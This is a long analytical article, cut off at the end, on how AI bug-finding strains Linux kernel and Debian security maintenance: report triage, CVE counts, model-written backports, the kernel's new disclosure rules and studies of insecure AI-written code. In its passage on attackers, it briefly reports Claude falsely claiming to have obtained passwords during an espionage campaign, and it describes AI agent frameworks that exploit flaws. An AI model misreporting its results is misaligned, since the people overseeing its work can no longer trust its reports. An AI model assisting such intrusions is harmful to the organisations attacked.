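In May, Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, described the kernel's security mailing list as almost entirely unmanageable, according to Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds* (2026). New kernel documentation explained that most bugs reported there were ordinary ones. The reporters didn't know the kernel's threat model, a description of which attacks the kernel should withstand. For instance, an administrator who uses a bug to do something the kernel already trusts administrators to do has gained nothing. Kroah-Hartman wrote in the abstract for a July keynote that the networking code was taking the brunt of the reports.

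Kroah-Hartman gave a fuller account at a conference in South Korea on 11 August. The best models are still wrong a quarter of the time, according to the slides for Kroah-Hartman's *LLMs and the kernel security process* (2026), which don't define "wrong". Samuel (2026), in *L'efficacité des LLMs pour la recherche de vulnérabilités*, a French summary of the talk, puts false positives at a quarter to a third and adds that sorting them out takes great familiarity with the code. If the slides' figure covers reports where no bug exists, it is much worse than curl's four out of 45, perhaps because kernel maintainers receive reports from anyone using any tool, whereas the curl figure comes from one well-funded scanner.

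The slides also show how cheap findings have become. An unnamed person spent $10,000 and three days searching 200 targets and got 108 verified critical findings, or about $93 each. Assessing and repairing just one of them could easily take more than $93 of even an experienced maintainer's time.

People often send the kernel team nearly identical reports at almost the same time. According to Samuel, Kroah-Hartman thinks that once a hosted model has found a bug for one user, it gives the result to others who ask similar questions. A reader of Samuel's summary offered a simpler explanation, that everyone uses the same four or five models and asks them much the same thing. That seems more likely, because a model given the same code and a similar request would find the same bug without any leak. Either way, whoever sorts the reports has to understand both versions to recognise a duplicate.

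The kernel team has responded by documenting the threat model, telling reporters to copy in the maintainers of the affected code, and finding money for a full-time developer to help. It also asks reporters to include an initial patch, a request that Samuel describes as a filter. A reporter who supplies a patch has to specify exactly what is wrong, and a maintainer can apply the patch and see whether the problem goes away.

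Since a model can write the patch too, asking for one does not prove that the reporter understands the code. One of Kroah-Hartman's own slides shows a command for generating a patch with the prompt "Fix this code". But a patch still gives the maintainer something to test, and a nonsensical patch is often easier to recognise than a nonsensical description.

A project that bans AI-written code can't make full use of this filter. If someone sends Gentoo an AI-written report of a flaw in one of its own tools, with a correct two-line patch from the same model, Gentoo's developers aren't allowed to commit the patch. A developer who has read it would also find it hard to write a different one. Gentoo could ask people to send reports without patches, but its developers would then have to judge each report from the text alone.

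### How much more work does Debian have?

Debian's security team looks after the current stable release, and a separate Long Term Support (LTS) team takes over older ones. Freexian (2026), the company that organises and pays for much of the LTS work, publishes monthly totals. The table uses its reports for October 2025 to February 2026 and for July 2026.

| Month | Paid contributors | Advisories | CVEs fixed | CVEs per advisory |
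|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 21 | 37 | 893 | 24 |
| November 2025 | 18 | 33 | 219 | 7 |
| December 2025 | 18 | 41 | 252 | 6 |
| January 2026 | 20 | 33 | 216 | 7 |
| February 2026 | 20 | 35 | 527 | 15 |
| July 2026 | 23 | 52 | 2,159 | 42 |

The team fixed ten times as many CVEs in July as in January but issued only 58% more advisories. It was also maintaining two releases, Debian 11 and Debian 12, instead of one, so a flaw present in both may appear twice in the total.

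Most of the increase probably comes from the Linux kernel. Its developers assign their own CVE identifiers and give one to almost any bug that can affect a running system, because it might turn out to be a vulnerability. One kernel update can therefore cover hundreds of CVEs. Freexian lists five regular kernel advisories for July but doesn't divide the CVEs by program. From November to January, advisories covered an average of six to seven CVEs each. If the other 47 advisories in July matched that average, they would account for about 300 CVEs and the kernel for about 1,850. The kernel's share may be lower than this estimate, since updates to the Chromium browser also cover many CVEs.

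Kernel developers were already assigning about 100 CVEs a week in 2025, before the surge in AI reports, according to Kroah-Hartman (2026) in *Linux in the Land of LLMs*. A few long lists of CVEs can also inflate a monthly total. The LTS total for October 2025 was four times November's, with only four more advisories. But the number of CVEs per kernel release has since tripled, and AI tools found most of the recent ones, so AI must explain part of the July total. The figures don't show how much, because Freexian counts repairs without recording who found the flaws.

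Advisory numbers give a better idea of the work in the current stable release, because Debian assigns them in sequence. The Exim advisory of 12 May was number 6265. According to Freexian, the security team had reached 6441 by some point in August, which means it issued 176 more advisories in at most 111 days. At its 2024 pace of 255 a year, the team would have issued about 77 in that time, so its rate had more than doubled. Long lists of kernel CVEs can't explain the increase, because each list counts as one advisory. The advisory numbers still don't show who or what found the flaws.

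Individual updates have also become larger. In the summer of 2026 Debian published a kernel update for Debian 13 that fixed 68 vulnerabilities, ten days after one that fixed 12, according to Slashdot's *Massive Debian 13 Linux Kernel Security Update Patches 68 Vulnerabilities*. One of the 68 let an ordinary user take control of the machine.

### Faster releases and quieter mailing lists

Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, decided in September 2026 to release kernel updates every two weeks. It had released regular stable updates every four weeks since August 2023, according to Ubuntu's *About kernel stable release updates (SRU)*. In a post quoted in Slashdot's *AI Finds So Many Linux Bugs* (2026), the company gave AI-driven bug discovery and the kernel's CVE practice as its reasons. Canonical also aims to publish a safe workaround within 24 to 48 hours of a flaw becoming public, while it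 prepares a patch, or to state clearly that none exists.

A shorter release cycle reduces the time a finished fix waits for the next release, but it doesn't help maintainers write fixes faster, and it leaves less time for testing. Canonical can assign paid staff to this work, while at Debian much of it would fall on volunteers.

Even reading vulnerability announcements has become a chore. Many projects post them to oss-security, a public mailing list. On 9 June 2026 David A. Wheeler proposed moving them to a separate list, blaming an "AI vulnpocalypse" in his subject line. Sylvain Beucler of Debian's LTS team reads oss-security to triage CVEs. In *Proposal* (Beucler, 2026) he instead asked projects to group their notices by release, since a release is usually when distributions have to act. He didn't need ten separate messages about a program that Debian doesn't package.

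Jeremy Stanley replied that grouping by release wouldn't suit every project. The ones he works with publish advisories before the fix is in any release, and distributions apply the patches directly. Beucler then suggested that such projects could at least avoid sending ten posts in a row. Each message took only a few minutes of somebody's attention, but by 2026 there were enough messages for that time to matter.

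*AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) reports on a broader Linux Foundation survey of 234 open-source contributors and maintainers, which dealt more with proposed code changes than with security reports. Respondents estimated that about a quarter of the changes in their queues were low quality or AI-generated. In projects with more than 50 contributors, the estimate was close to a third. Maintainers of those projects worried most about burnout, while those of smaller projects worried most about code quality.

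The survey's category combines two different things, and an AI-generated change may be excellent, so the survey can't show how much of the queue was a waste of time. It also relies on what people said about themselves and their projects. About a third of projects had a formal policy allowing AI-assisted contributions, and one in ten banned them. Three in four maintainers used AI tools to help vet contributions, most often to summarise a change or check its logic for errors.

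### How does a model write a repair or a backport?

To write a new repair, a model starts with the reported flaw and an input that triggers it. It reads the code around the failure, locates the mistake, edits the source and compiles the program. It then runs the triggering input again. If the program still fails, the model revises its edit and tries again. Finally, it runs the project's existing tests to check whether the repair has broken anything else.

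A backport starts with a correct fix for a newer version of a program. Git, the version-tracking program most projects use, can try to copy that fix to the older version, which developers call cherry-picking. It searches the old source for the lines that surround the change in the new one, and makes the edit if they match. If somebody rewrote that part of the program between the two versions, Git reports a conflict that a person has to resolve.

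A model can take over at that point. It compares the two versions, finds the old code that does the same job and rewrites the change to fit. It should also search the project's history for when the flaw was introduced, because the old version may never have had it. If the repair uses a function that the old version lacks, the model has to backport that function too or find another way. The tests are the same as for a new repair, except that the triggering input may also need adapting. That input should make the unpatched old version fail, which confirms that the flaw is present, and the patched version should handle it correctly.

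Passing these tests doesn't prove that a repair is correct. For the Exim flaw, a test might close the encrypted connection and send one more byte. A poor patch could reject only that exact sequence and leave the freed memory open to a slightly different one. Another might stop the crash by silently discarding the message. A function in the old version may also behave slightly differently from the function of the same name in the new one, so a nearly literal copy of the upstream repair could compile but do the wrong thing.

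Backporting is one of the better jobs to give a model because a reviewer can at least compare the backport with the upstream patch and ask about every difference, which isn't possible with a new fix. It is also the kind of repair that distributions do most.

### How often are the repairs right?

The evidence is mixed on whether AI can fix the vulnerabilities it finds. Jim Zemlin, who heads the Linux Foundation, is more optimistic than most maintainers. "If AI can find vulnerabilities, it can fix them," he said, in a line Kroah-Hartman quoted on a slide.

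In early 2026, Kroah-Hartman used what he called a really stupid prompt to have a model list 60 problems in the kernel and write a fix for each. About two-thirds of the patches were right, and the others were wrong but still pointed to something fairly real. Even the correct ones needed a person to clean them up, write a better description and fit them into the kernel. In his August slides, he complains that models add too many comments to the code and too much text to the description of a change, faults that aren't dangerous but that somebody has to remove.

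OSS Scanner proposed patches for many of its findings in curl, and some were almost exactly what was needed. More often, a developer had to work through the long report and write the fix. When Stenberg described the results, eleven of the reported bugs had still not been fixed. Results were also mixed in the AI Cyber Challenge, where the systems repaired most of the planted flaws they found but none of the six real ones they found in C, the language of curl and the kernel.

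Google's CodeMender searches for the underlying cause of a flaw with a debugger, fuzzing and static analysis, and uses a model to compare the old and new code for unwanted changes. In October 2025 Google announced that CodeMender had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects over six months. Google's researchers reviewed every patch before sending it. The fixes show that the system can produce acceptable repairs, but Google didn't say how many drafts its researchers rejected, so the success rate can't be calculated.

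PortGPT, a research system for backporting published in 2025, correctly ported 89% of 1,815 patches from existing collections, many of them probably simple, and 62% of another 146 that its developers considered complex. Linux kernel maintainers also accepted nine of its backports. Models have improved a great deal since then, so today's systems would probably do better on both sets. Some gap between the two rates is likely to remain, because the hard cases are those where the older and newer versions of the code differ most.

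The most important backporting effort in Linux already uses AI tools. The kernel's long-term maintainers pick fixes from the current source and apply them to older versions, which distributions then ship. In the February debate that Lucas Nussbaum opened on Debian's voting list, the kernel developer Ted Ts'o wrote that these maintainers had used neural networks to select fixes since before LLMs arrived, and were now using LLM-based tools to resolve conflicts when applying them. LWN reported that Sasha Levin, one of these maintainers, had presented some of his work with LLMs at a conference in 2025.

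Nobody has published an error rate for AI-assisted kernel backports. People have long made mistakes in backports without AI, so a fair test would have to compare error rates with and without it, version by version. Still, people with much to lose from a bad backport have decided that AI tools are worth using.

### When does a draft save time?

A model's draft helps a maintainer only if checking it takes sufficiently less time than writing the repair. Suppose a backport takes *w* hours to write by hand, checking a draft takes *c* hours, and a draft is right with probability *p*. A maintainer who starts from a draft spends *c* hours checking it and, if it is wrong, another *w* hours writing the backport from scratch. The average is *c* + (1 − *p*)*w* hours, which is less than *w* when *c* is less than *pw*.

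In Kroah-Hartman's trial, two-thirds of the drafts were right. At that rate, a draft for a three-hour backport saves time on average only if the maintainer can check it in under two hours. A draft that fixes a missing length check saves almost no time, because most of the work is understanding the code, which the maintainer has to do either way. Drafts save more time on a long, mechanical change that has to go into several old versions, because typing and adjusting take many hours and each step is easy to verify.

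The formula assumes that the maintainer catches every bad draft. The harm from a plausible but bad patch that slips through far outweighs the time it saved, and a tired reviewer is more likely to miss one. The formula also leaves out the possibility that a wrong draft may still lead the maintainer to the right function, so writing the repair afterwards takes less than *w*.

In the Linux Foundation survey, people who used AI estimated that it roughly halved the time they spent writing code and cut review time by more than 40%. About one in five said it slowed them down on the most complex tasks. These are impressions, and they presumably leave out people who stopped using the tools because they found them useless. But they are consistent with the formula, which also places the gains in easier tasks.

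Who spends the hours also matters. A Debian maintainer who has a model draft a backport and then checks it both saves *w* and spends *c*. When a stranger submits the draft, the stranger saves *w* but the maintainer spends *c*, which is the imbalance Spreemann complained about. A general ban on AI output covers both cases, though its supporters are mostly thinking of submissions from strangers, and people who want to use AI for security are mostly thinking of maintainers using it themselves.

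Reviewing with a model avoids most of this difficulty, since the model's comments needn't end up in the program. Curl uses AI tools alongside human reviewers to examine proposed changes. Stenberg (2026) finds human reviews much better overall and doesn't think the tools can replace them. But when the humans can find nothing more in a complicated change, the tools often find another problem or two, and more often than not these are worth fixing. The kernel developers use a tool called Sashiko to review every patch sent to their mailing list, according to Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds on How AI is Impacting the Hunt*.

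Security fixes written by humans need this scrutiny too. Stenberg reports that whenever curl publishes vulnerabilities and their fixes, many researchers immediately use AI models to check the fixes for omissions and the surrounding code for similar mistakes. A project that ran the same checks before publishing would find some of these problems first.

### What is left for Debian to backport

Debian 13 uses kernel 6.12, which the long-term maintainers support, so much of the kernel backporting behind Debian's largest CVE totals happens upstream, partly with LLMs. Geiger's ban exempted upstream work, so Debian could have kept shipping those fixes. Debian's kernel developers would still have had to package and test them, and adapt any that conflicted with Debian's patches, without LLMs.

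A ban on AI output would mainly affect smaller programs that have no long-term upstream versions. In July, the LTS team published fixes for software including the data-processing tool jq, the image editor ImageMagick and the PDF library Poppler. For each flaw, someone had to work out whether Debian's older version contained it and whether the upstream fix would work in that version.

Curl shows how such work accumulates. Shortly before version 8.23.0 came out in October, Debian's *CVE-2026-18924* page listed one curl flaw as fixed in Debian's development versions but still open in Debian 12 and Debian 13. The flaw concerns HTTP/2 Server Push, a feature that lets a server send files before the client asks for them. Debian may have considered it too minor for an immediate update. The curl project plans to remove the feature, but Debian can hardly do that in a stable release. Stenberg's advisories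 help by stating which versions each flaw affects. He also sells backports of security fixes for any version of curl a customer wants. Debian's volunteers write their own, and 81 vulnerabilities in less than a year require 81 decisions for each old version before anyone writes a fix.

A model could prepare many of those decisions, for instance by finding the change that introduced each flaw. Models are still poor judges of severity, as curl's reviewers found, so a person would have to decide which flaws deserve an update. Having a model draft the backports would help only as far as Debian could test them. The Debian LTS Team's *LTS Team Meeting Notes* (2026) from February record a plan to stop spending scarce hours on packages with no known users. They also mention a trial of automatic regression tests, which check that an update hasn't broken anything that used to work. The trial generated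 so many jobs that it brought down the server.

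## What changes when attackers use the same models?

When upstream has published a fix that Debian has not yet shipped, attackers can study the fix to learn where Debian's users are still vulnerable. This was always possible, but it took skill and time. The models that search code for maintainers can also do this work for attackers, who are not bound by any distribution's rules on contributions.

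### Unknown flaws and published repairs

A model can help an attacker carry out zero-day attacks by finding unknown flaws, or N-day attacks by using a published patch to identify the flaw it fixes.

Open source makes it easier for attackers to find flaws and to learn about them from published fixes. Someone attacking a closed program has to reconstruct its logic from machine code, whereas anyone can download an open program's source, build scripts and tests. A company that sells closed software can also hide a security fix among hundreds of other changes in one update, but open-source projects normally publish each change separately, showing the old lines next to the new ones and often explaining the change.

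Linux developers sometimes try to hide a security fix among ordinary changes by posting it publicly without mentioning why it matters and telling only a closed list of security engineers. Hyunwoo Kim did this in spring 2026, after he realised that the fixes for Copy Fail were insufficient. According to *AI is Breaking Two Vulnerability Cultures* (jefftk, 2026), someone else noticed his change, understood its importance and shared this publicly, which ended the embargo.

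That person may not have used a model, but a model could have helped. When jefftk gave three models a kernel change with its description, all three identified it as a security fix. With only the changed lines, Gemini's answer was "definitely", ChatGPT's was "probably" and Claude's was "probably not". The test was informal, with one attempt per model and no changes unrelated to security for comparison.

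A stable distribution is more exposed to N-day attacks than its upstreams. People who run the newest version can install a fix as soon as upstream releases it, while Debian's users wait for a backport. An embargo can remove that wait, as it did for Exim, but most flaws are not embargoed. With Copy Fail, an attacker who understood the public fix in early April could have had a month's head start on the distributions.

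Debian also deliberately holds back fixes for less serious flaws, which makes sense if few attackers bother with them. If a model can try hundreds of these flaws with little effort, or combine several into one attack, more of them may become worth exploiting. This is an inference, and investigators have not reported seeing it in Debian.

One advantage of older code is that Debian's stable release doesn't contain flaws that upstream introduced after the freeze. An attacker who starts from a new fix must therefore first check whether the old version is vulnerable, though models can help with that too.

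### What have investigators seen attackers do?

In 2025, AI companies mostly saw attackers use their models to do familiar things faster. OpenAI wrote in its October report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), that attackers were adding AI to old methods and not gaining new offensive abilities from its models. In November, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) described a new phase, in which attackers used malware that could use AI to change its behaviour while running.

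Anthropic reported a more ambitious operation that month, in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). A group that the company linked to the Chinese state had used Claude Code for 80 to 90% of the work in attacks on about thirty organisations, and had succeeded against a few. The attackers relied mainly on ordinary open-source security testing tools. Claude made mistakes, such as claiming to have obtained passwords that did not work.

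The first known case of a zero-day exploit probably developed with AI came in May 2026. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), several criminal groups had planned to use it to attack many machines at once through a popular open-source program for administering computers over the web. Their script bypassed the program's two-factor authentication, but they still needed a valid password. Google reported the flaw to the developers and thinks it may have prevented the attack.

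Google's analysts had "high confidence" that an AI model had helped find the flaw and exploit it. They pointed to the script's many tutorial-style comments, its textbook formatting and an invented severity score. These are good evidence that a model wrote the script, but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, since a person could have found it and asked a model for the code. The flaw came from a mistaken assumption about whom to trust, which a fuzzer would probably miss but a model might well notice.

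State-backed groups also used models to study flaws. Google saw APT45, which it links to North Korea, send thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse published CVEs and check whether exploits for them worked. Another group told Gemini to act as a security expert and help find flaws in router software. Others experimented with an add-on for Claude that draws on more than 85,000 past vulnerabilities from a Chinese bug-bounty site.

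By November 2026, attackers were moving beyond simple prompts to frameworks in which several AI agents work on their own, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026). One framework exploited already patched flaws without human input, Markovic (2026) reports in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits with no human in*. State-backed groups and criminals are both adopting generative AI, and attackers use these frameworks to speed up multi-stage intrusions, according to Arghire (2026) in *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says*.

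Investigators have observed AI-run attacks through known flaws, but in the one zero-day case they inferred AI's role from the style of a script. Laboratory demonstrations have gone further. OpenAI's system validated 948 ways to take control of a Linux machine, and Claude Mythos Preview built a working demonstration of the certificate-forgery flaw in wolfSSL. Attackers may have done similar things unnoticed, since they have good reason to keep unknown flaws secret.

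### How quickly do attacks follow disclosure?

Google Threat Intelligence Group found in *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) that AI was measurably changing the pace of both vulnerability discovery and exploitation. Attackers exploited 141 newly disclosed vulnerabilities from January to August 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025, according to Greig (2026), in *Google*. That is about 18 a month, up from about 11. Monthly disclosures also more than doubled, from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. If every month had at least as many disclosures as January, attackers exploited fewer than one in 280 of the vulnerabilities disclosed over that period.

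Google's analysts attribute the observed rise in exploitation to attackers quickly exploiting serious known flaws, rather than to large numbers of zero-days. They are less certain about AI's role, which is partly inferred. Attackers may find it easier, they think, to have AI tools compare patches, product versions and announcements than to search for new flaws.

According to Kovacs (2026), in *Google*, the same study found that AI-discovered vulnerabilities are more likely to let an attacker run code remotely. This may partly reflect what people use the models to examine. Either way, defenders who use AI are publishing fixes that attackers have good reason to read.

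Attackers were speeding up before LLMs could help them much. *How Low Can You Go?* (2024), from Google's Mandiant unit, measured how long after a patch attackers first exploited a flaw. The average fell from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to 32 days in 2021 and 2022, and to five days in 2023. Attackers exploited 29% of 2023's N-days (flaws first exploited after a patch is available) within a week of the patch and 56% within a month. In May 2025, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre forecast in *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* that AI would almost certainly shorten the interval further.

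Attackers could easily exploit a serious flaw first if its fix waited for Debian's next point release, so Debian's security team has to recognise such flaws among a growing number of lesser ones. Faster backporting also can't prevent attacks that begin before a fix exists. VulnCheck's review of the first half of 2025 found that about 32% of newly exploited flaws had come under attack on or before the day their CVE was published.

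### Would an attacker have found the same flaw?

Repairing a flaw deprives attackers of it only if they already knew of it or would have found it. Suppose defenders repair 100 flaws in a year. If attackers would have found six of them, the work deprives attackers of those six, but it also gives them 100 repairs to study and use against people who update slowly. If attackers would have found 60, the same work does far more good. Sometimes attackers already know of a flaw, as with the one in SQLite that only they knew about until Google's Big Sleep found it.

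Researchers have tried to estimate this overlap for two decades. Rescorla (2005), in *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?*, studied it indirectly, without measuring rediscovery itself. If a program has few flaws, fixing them should soon make new ones harder to find, and two people searching it should often find the same ones. He examined the published vulnerabilities of four operating systems and found no clear sign that flaws were running out. He concluded that rediscovery might be rare, in which case publishing flaws could do more harm than good.

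*Milk or Wine* (Ozment and Schechter, 2006) found more reason for optimism. It traced 140 vulnerabilities in OpenBSD, reported over seven and a half years, to the versions that introduced them. About 62% predated the study period. Developers reported fewer of these old flaws as time went on, so searching seemed to reduce the number left, but slowly. Half took at least 2.6 years to be found.

Two studies in 2017 measured the overlap more directly and got different answers. *Taking Stock*, by Herr, Schneier and Morris, counted duplicate reports among more than 4,300 vulnerabilities in Chrome, Firefox, Android and OpenSSL, and estimated that 15 to 20% had at least two independent discoverers within a year. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, by Ablon and Bogart of the RAND Corporation, examined more than 200 zero-day exploits from a private group that had kept them secret. It estimated that outsiders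 found and disclosed about 5.7% of such flaws in a year, and that an exploit lasted 6.9 years on average.

The difference is understandable because popular browsers attract many researchers who look in similar places, often for a reward, while exploit developers prefer flaws that nobody else is likely to find. Neither study directly measured how often attackers find the flaws that defenders find, which is what a distribution would like to know. Herr and colleagues compared defenders with other defenders, and the RAND study counted only discoveries that became public.

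### Do shared models raise the overlap?

People who use the same few models on the same code, with similar instructions, are likely to get similar results. According to jefftk, Kuan-Ting Chen independently reported Kim's kernel flaw nine hours after Kim did. In the oss-security thread that Coopersmith contributed to, Clemens Lang reported that several groups using LLMs were finding the same flaws during a single embargo. Willy Tarreau, a kernel developer whom Willison (2026) quotes, said the kernel's security list was getting duplicates daily, which "never happened before".

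Tarreau also tried this himself, asking a model on his own computer to look for one class of bug throughout the kernel's networking code. It found a bug that others had recently published. He had given it no hint about that bug, though choosing the class may have narrowed the search. The test suggests that an attacker doesn't need the strongest model, or an account with a company that monitors its customers.

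Maintainers notice duplicates, but nobody has published the share of AI-found flaws that a second party finds within a year, so there is no new percentage to compare with those from 2017. The kernel is one of the most thoroughly searched programs in the world, yet according to Fadilpašić's report, about two-thirds of the flaws that OpenAI found in it were not yet under public discussion. In an obscure Debian package, the overlap could be small because so few people look for flaws.

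The more that people using similar models find the same flaws, the less a distribution that bans AI needs to search popular programs itself, because other defenders will probably find those flaws and repair them upstream. But there may be no other defenders searching the software that the distribution develops itself, such as dpkg, so the same overlap makes it more likely that an attacker will find a flaw there that the distribution could have found with a similar model.

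### The kernel stops treating AI-found bugs as secret

Linux kernel developers used to handle most security reports privately. An earlier version of the kernel documentation's *Security bugs* told people to report flaws to the maintainers and the security team, and to use a public list only if the flaw was already public or trivial to discover. Once a fix was ready, developers could delay publishing it for up to seven days, or 14 in exceptional cases, so that others could test it and prepare to distribute it.

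On 6 May 2026 Linus Torvalds proposed that any security bug found by AI should be public. He argued that a bug found with more or less standard tools isn't a secret, and that keeping it off public lists only makes it harder to deal with. Tarreau, who was drafting new guidance, mostly agreed but thought this "only 99.9% true" (Tarreau 2026, *Documentation*). He had found bugs with such tools himself, and knew that results depended on how a person used them and even more on luck. He wanted an exception for bugs that others probably couldn't find, but didn't know how to word it, since most reporters believed they had done something exceptional.

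Joshua Peisach objected to immediate disclosure. He argued that a flaw anyone could find with an LLM was still well hidden, because somebody had to look for it. Announcing it would alert many more people to a flaw that few had known about. Peisach (2026), in *Documentation*, cited Dirty Frag, a kernel flaw that became public with no patch after someone reportedly broke the embargo. He asked whether the rule could at least be temporary, since a program contains only a finite number of bugs.

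Tarreau answered that the security team had been seeing about one duplicate report a day. He argued that if one person's LLM could find a bug, someone else's could too, and criminals might have been exploiting the bug for weeks. He disputed Peisach's account of Dirty Frag. He also insisted that reproducers (the code or steps that trigger a bug) stay private, because this would slow down unskilled attackers, who he thought did the most damage. As for making the rule temporary, he noted that the developers regularly updated the document anyway.

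Willy Tarreau already planned to rewrite the Linux kernel's guidance on reporting bugs, because the instructions on what to make public were scattered over several sections. On 8 May, he proposed telling anyone who had found a bug with AI assistance to "treat it as public". Greg Kroah-Hartman approved the wording the next day, and the kernel's documentation maintainer accepted the changes on 12 May. Linus Torvalds later called handling such bugs on a private list "a waste of time for everybody involved", according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says AI bug reports have made the Linux security mailing*. Coopersmith noted that the developers of the DNS servers BIND, Unbound and PowerDNS seemed to be reaching similar conclusions.

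In November, Torvalds merged the rewritten guide, which expands the May rule, for Linux 7.4-rc5. Someone who finds a bug with AI now publicly posts the fix and a description of it, without explaining how to exploit the bug. They send the full report and the reproducer privately to the maintainers, with a pointer to the public patch. This keeps more of the dangerous detail private than in May, when Tarreau still wanted reporters to copy AI-assisted reports to public lists.

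According to the guide, secrecy "would protect nobody" because several researchers often find such bugs on the same day (Pogorelec, 2026, *Linux kernel rewrites its security bug reporting rules*). Public handling also improves the fix, because several groups of kernel developers run automatic tests on patches posted to the mailing lists, and the Sashiko reviewer examines them too. Patches sent privately miss these checks (Rudra, 2026, *Ignore Linux Kernel Maintainers for 7 Days, Face Consequences*).

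The guide is also stricter with reporters. They must test the reproducer and any proposed patch, and they should doubt the finding if the tool can't produce a working reproducer. If they don't answer questions within seven days, the developers will probably drop the report. Maintainers should ignore alarming language from an LLM and judge only the technical facts, according to Antipov's *Нашли дыру в Linux с помощью ИИ — забудьте о секретности* (2026).

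Torvalds and Tarreau have a strong case that secrecy gains little time when many people are finding the same bug. But Peisach is right that an attacker who could have found a flaw may not have done so. Whether publishing the flaw helps depends on how likely attackers are to know about it already and how soon users get the fix. People who run the newest kernel get it quickly, but users of a stable distribution wait longer and so bear more of the risk.

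Distributions also lose advance notice. With Exim, they had the fix for nearly two days before attackers could see it. When someone finds a kernel flaw with AI, distributions now see the fix at the same time as everyone else. Debian 13 receives most of these fixes through the long-term kernel, but someone still has to judge how urgently to ship them without a public explanation of the danger. Attackers don't have that explanation either, but they can use a model to work out the danger from the fix. It would have been unclear whether Geiger's ban allowed Debian's kernel maintainers to do the same.

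The kernel developers also won't process a report that names only a distribution's kernel, so anyone who finds a flaw in Debian's copy first has to identify the affected upstream version or commit.

### Who gains more from the models?

Defenders know what their code is meant to do and can search a change for flaws before releasing it. For now, many also have better tools than attackers. Anthropic and OpenAI gave selected defenders access to their strongest bug-finding models before the public, and both companies scan some open-source projects for free. Once a fix is installed on a machine, attackers can no longer use that flaw there, even if they paid to find it.

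Attackers need only one usable flaw. In the same oss-security thread as Coopersmith, Tarreau argued that determination matters more to attackers than the strength of the model, because a researcher can run a small model repeatedly. A bigger model finds flaws faster, which mainly helps defenders, who have to find as many as possible. Attackers also don't need a maintainer's approval, and their code doesn't have to work on seven processor architectures.

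One flaw is often not enough, though. The criminals with the two-factor bypass still needed passwords, and most of OpenAI's kernel flaws are useful only to an attacker who can already run programs on the machine. Even when one flaw is enough, a defender's search can still help. Suppose a program has 20 flaws and an attacker has a 10% chance of finding each, so the chance of finding at least one is 88%. If the maintainers find and repair 18 first, that chance falls to 19%. It may fall further if both sides use similar models, because the two remaining flaws are probably ones that such models tend to miss.

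That calculation applies only to machines that have the fixes. An attacker targeting a machine without them doesn't need to search for flaws, because the maintainers have published 18. A thorough search upstream can therefore leave users worse off for a while if their distribution ships fixes slowly, especially if attackers would not have found most of the flaws themselves.

Defenders' early access to better models is temporary. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was finding critical flaws in the Linux kernel by September 2026, and attackers can run open-weight models without a company monitoring their use. Debian will maintain the program versions in Debian 13 until 2030, while the models available to attackers keep improving.

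## Does accepting AI-written code bring in new vulnerabilities?

Matthias Geiger cited security in defence of his ban but gave no figures on the flaws that models introduce. Several research groups have measured these flaws, and their results depend heavily on whether they examined a model's original code or the code that remained after developers had reviewed it.

### What models write before anyone reviews it

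*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge et al., 2026) removed the faulty code behind 150 real vulnerabilities and asked six AI agents to rewrite it, without mentioning security. Each vulnerability was used for three tasks, in which agents replaced a function, a whole file or a large part of the program, for a total of 450 tasks. Hidden tests checked whether the new code worked and whether the original attack still succeeded. Depending on the model, 73.6% to 91.3% of the results worked, but the best model, Claude Fable 5, produced code that was both working and secure in only 25.1% of the tasks.

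These rates do not describe ordinary code, because Wu and colleagues favoured vulnerabilities with large fixes in large projects, and each vulnerability was a mistake that somebody, presumably a human in nearly every case, had already made. The study did not test programmers on the same tasks, so nobody knows whether people would have done better.

The models did best on memory errors, where 34.3% of attempts both worked and were secure. They almost never stopped a program from revealing data it should withhold (0.7%). A programmer can spot a missing length check by reading the code, but must know how people will use the program to decide who may see which data. Asking for secure code in one added sentence raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 24.7% to 46.2%, but barely helped DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

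Security experts also examined 20 failed attempts by each model. GPT-5.6 Sol often rebuilt the original project's code from memory, including its vulnerability, and Claude Fable 5 produced the most word-for-word copies. The tasks made this more likely because they involved writing a missing part of an existing program. Still, a contributor who doesn't know where a function came from can't tell whether someone has already published an attack on it.

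Models also copy mistakes from the surrounding code. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) removed code at the site of 20 known memory errors in real C and C++ projects and asked agents to fill it in. In one copy of each project, similar code elsewhere contained the necessary check, and in a second copy it did not. Across five models, the share of answers that compiled and withstood the known attack was on average 35.4 percentage points lower in the second copy. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it fell from 91% to 42%. Warning the agents not to copy bugs narrowed the difference but didn't eliminate it.

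Debian knowingly leaves some minor flaws in its stable release, so a model that writes new code there may imitate them. Backporting is probably safer in this respect, because the model works from an upstream patch that contains the missing check.

Unlike the other two groups, Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026), in *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, compared the models with people. They collected 787,562 functions from open-source projects, had three families of models write each one again from its description, and ran the same static analysis tool on every version. The table gives the share of functions in which the tool found at least one possible security problem.

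| Language | People | OpenAI models | DeepSeek-Coder | Qwen2.5-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 5.6% | 8.0% | 8.0% | 5.7% |
| Java | 3.0% | 8.2% | 19.6% | 6.1% |
| C | 8.9% | 9.4% | 9.1% | 6.7% |

In C, the language of the Linux kernel and much other basic software in Debian, people's code had more of the findings that the tool rated most serious, but their functions were much longer. Adjusted for average function length, people's code had about 1.8 serious findings per 1,000 lines, compared with 1.5 for OpenAI's model, 1.9 for Qwen and 5.8 for DeepSeek. Shorter code is an advantage only if it does the same job, and Improta and colleagues think the models often left out error handling and input checks.

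The comparison is also somewhat biased against the models. Projects had already accepted the human-written functions, while the AI versions came straight from a short description. All three model families are now old, too.

### What is left after review

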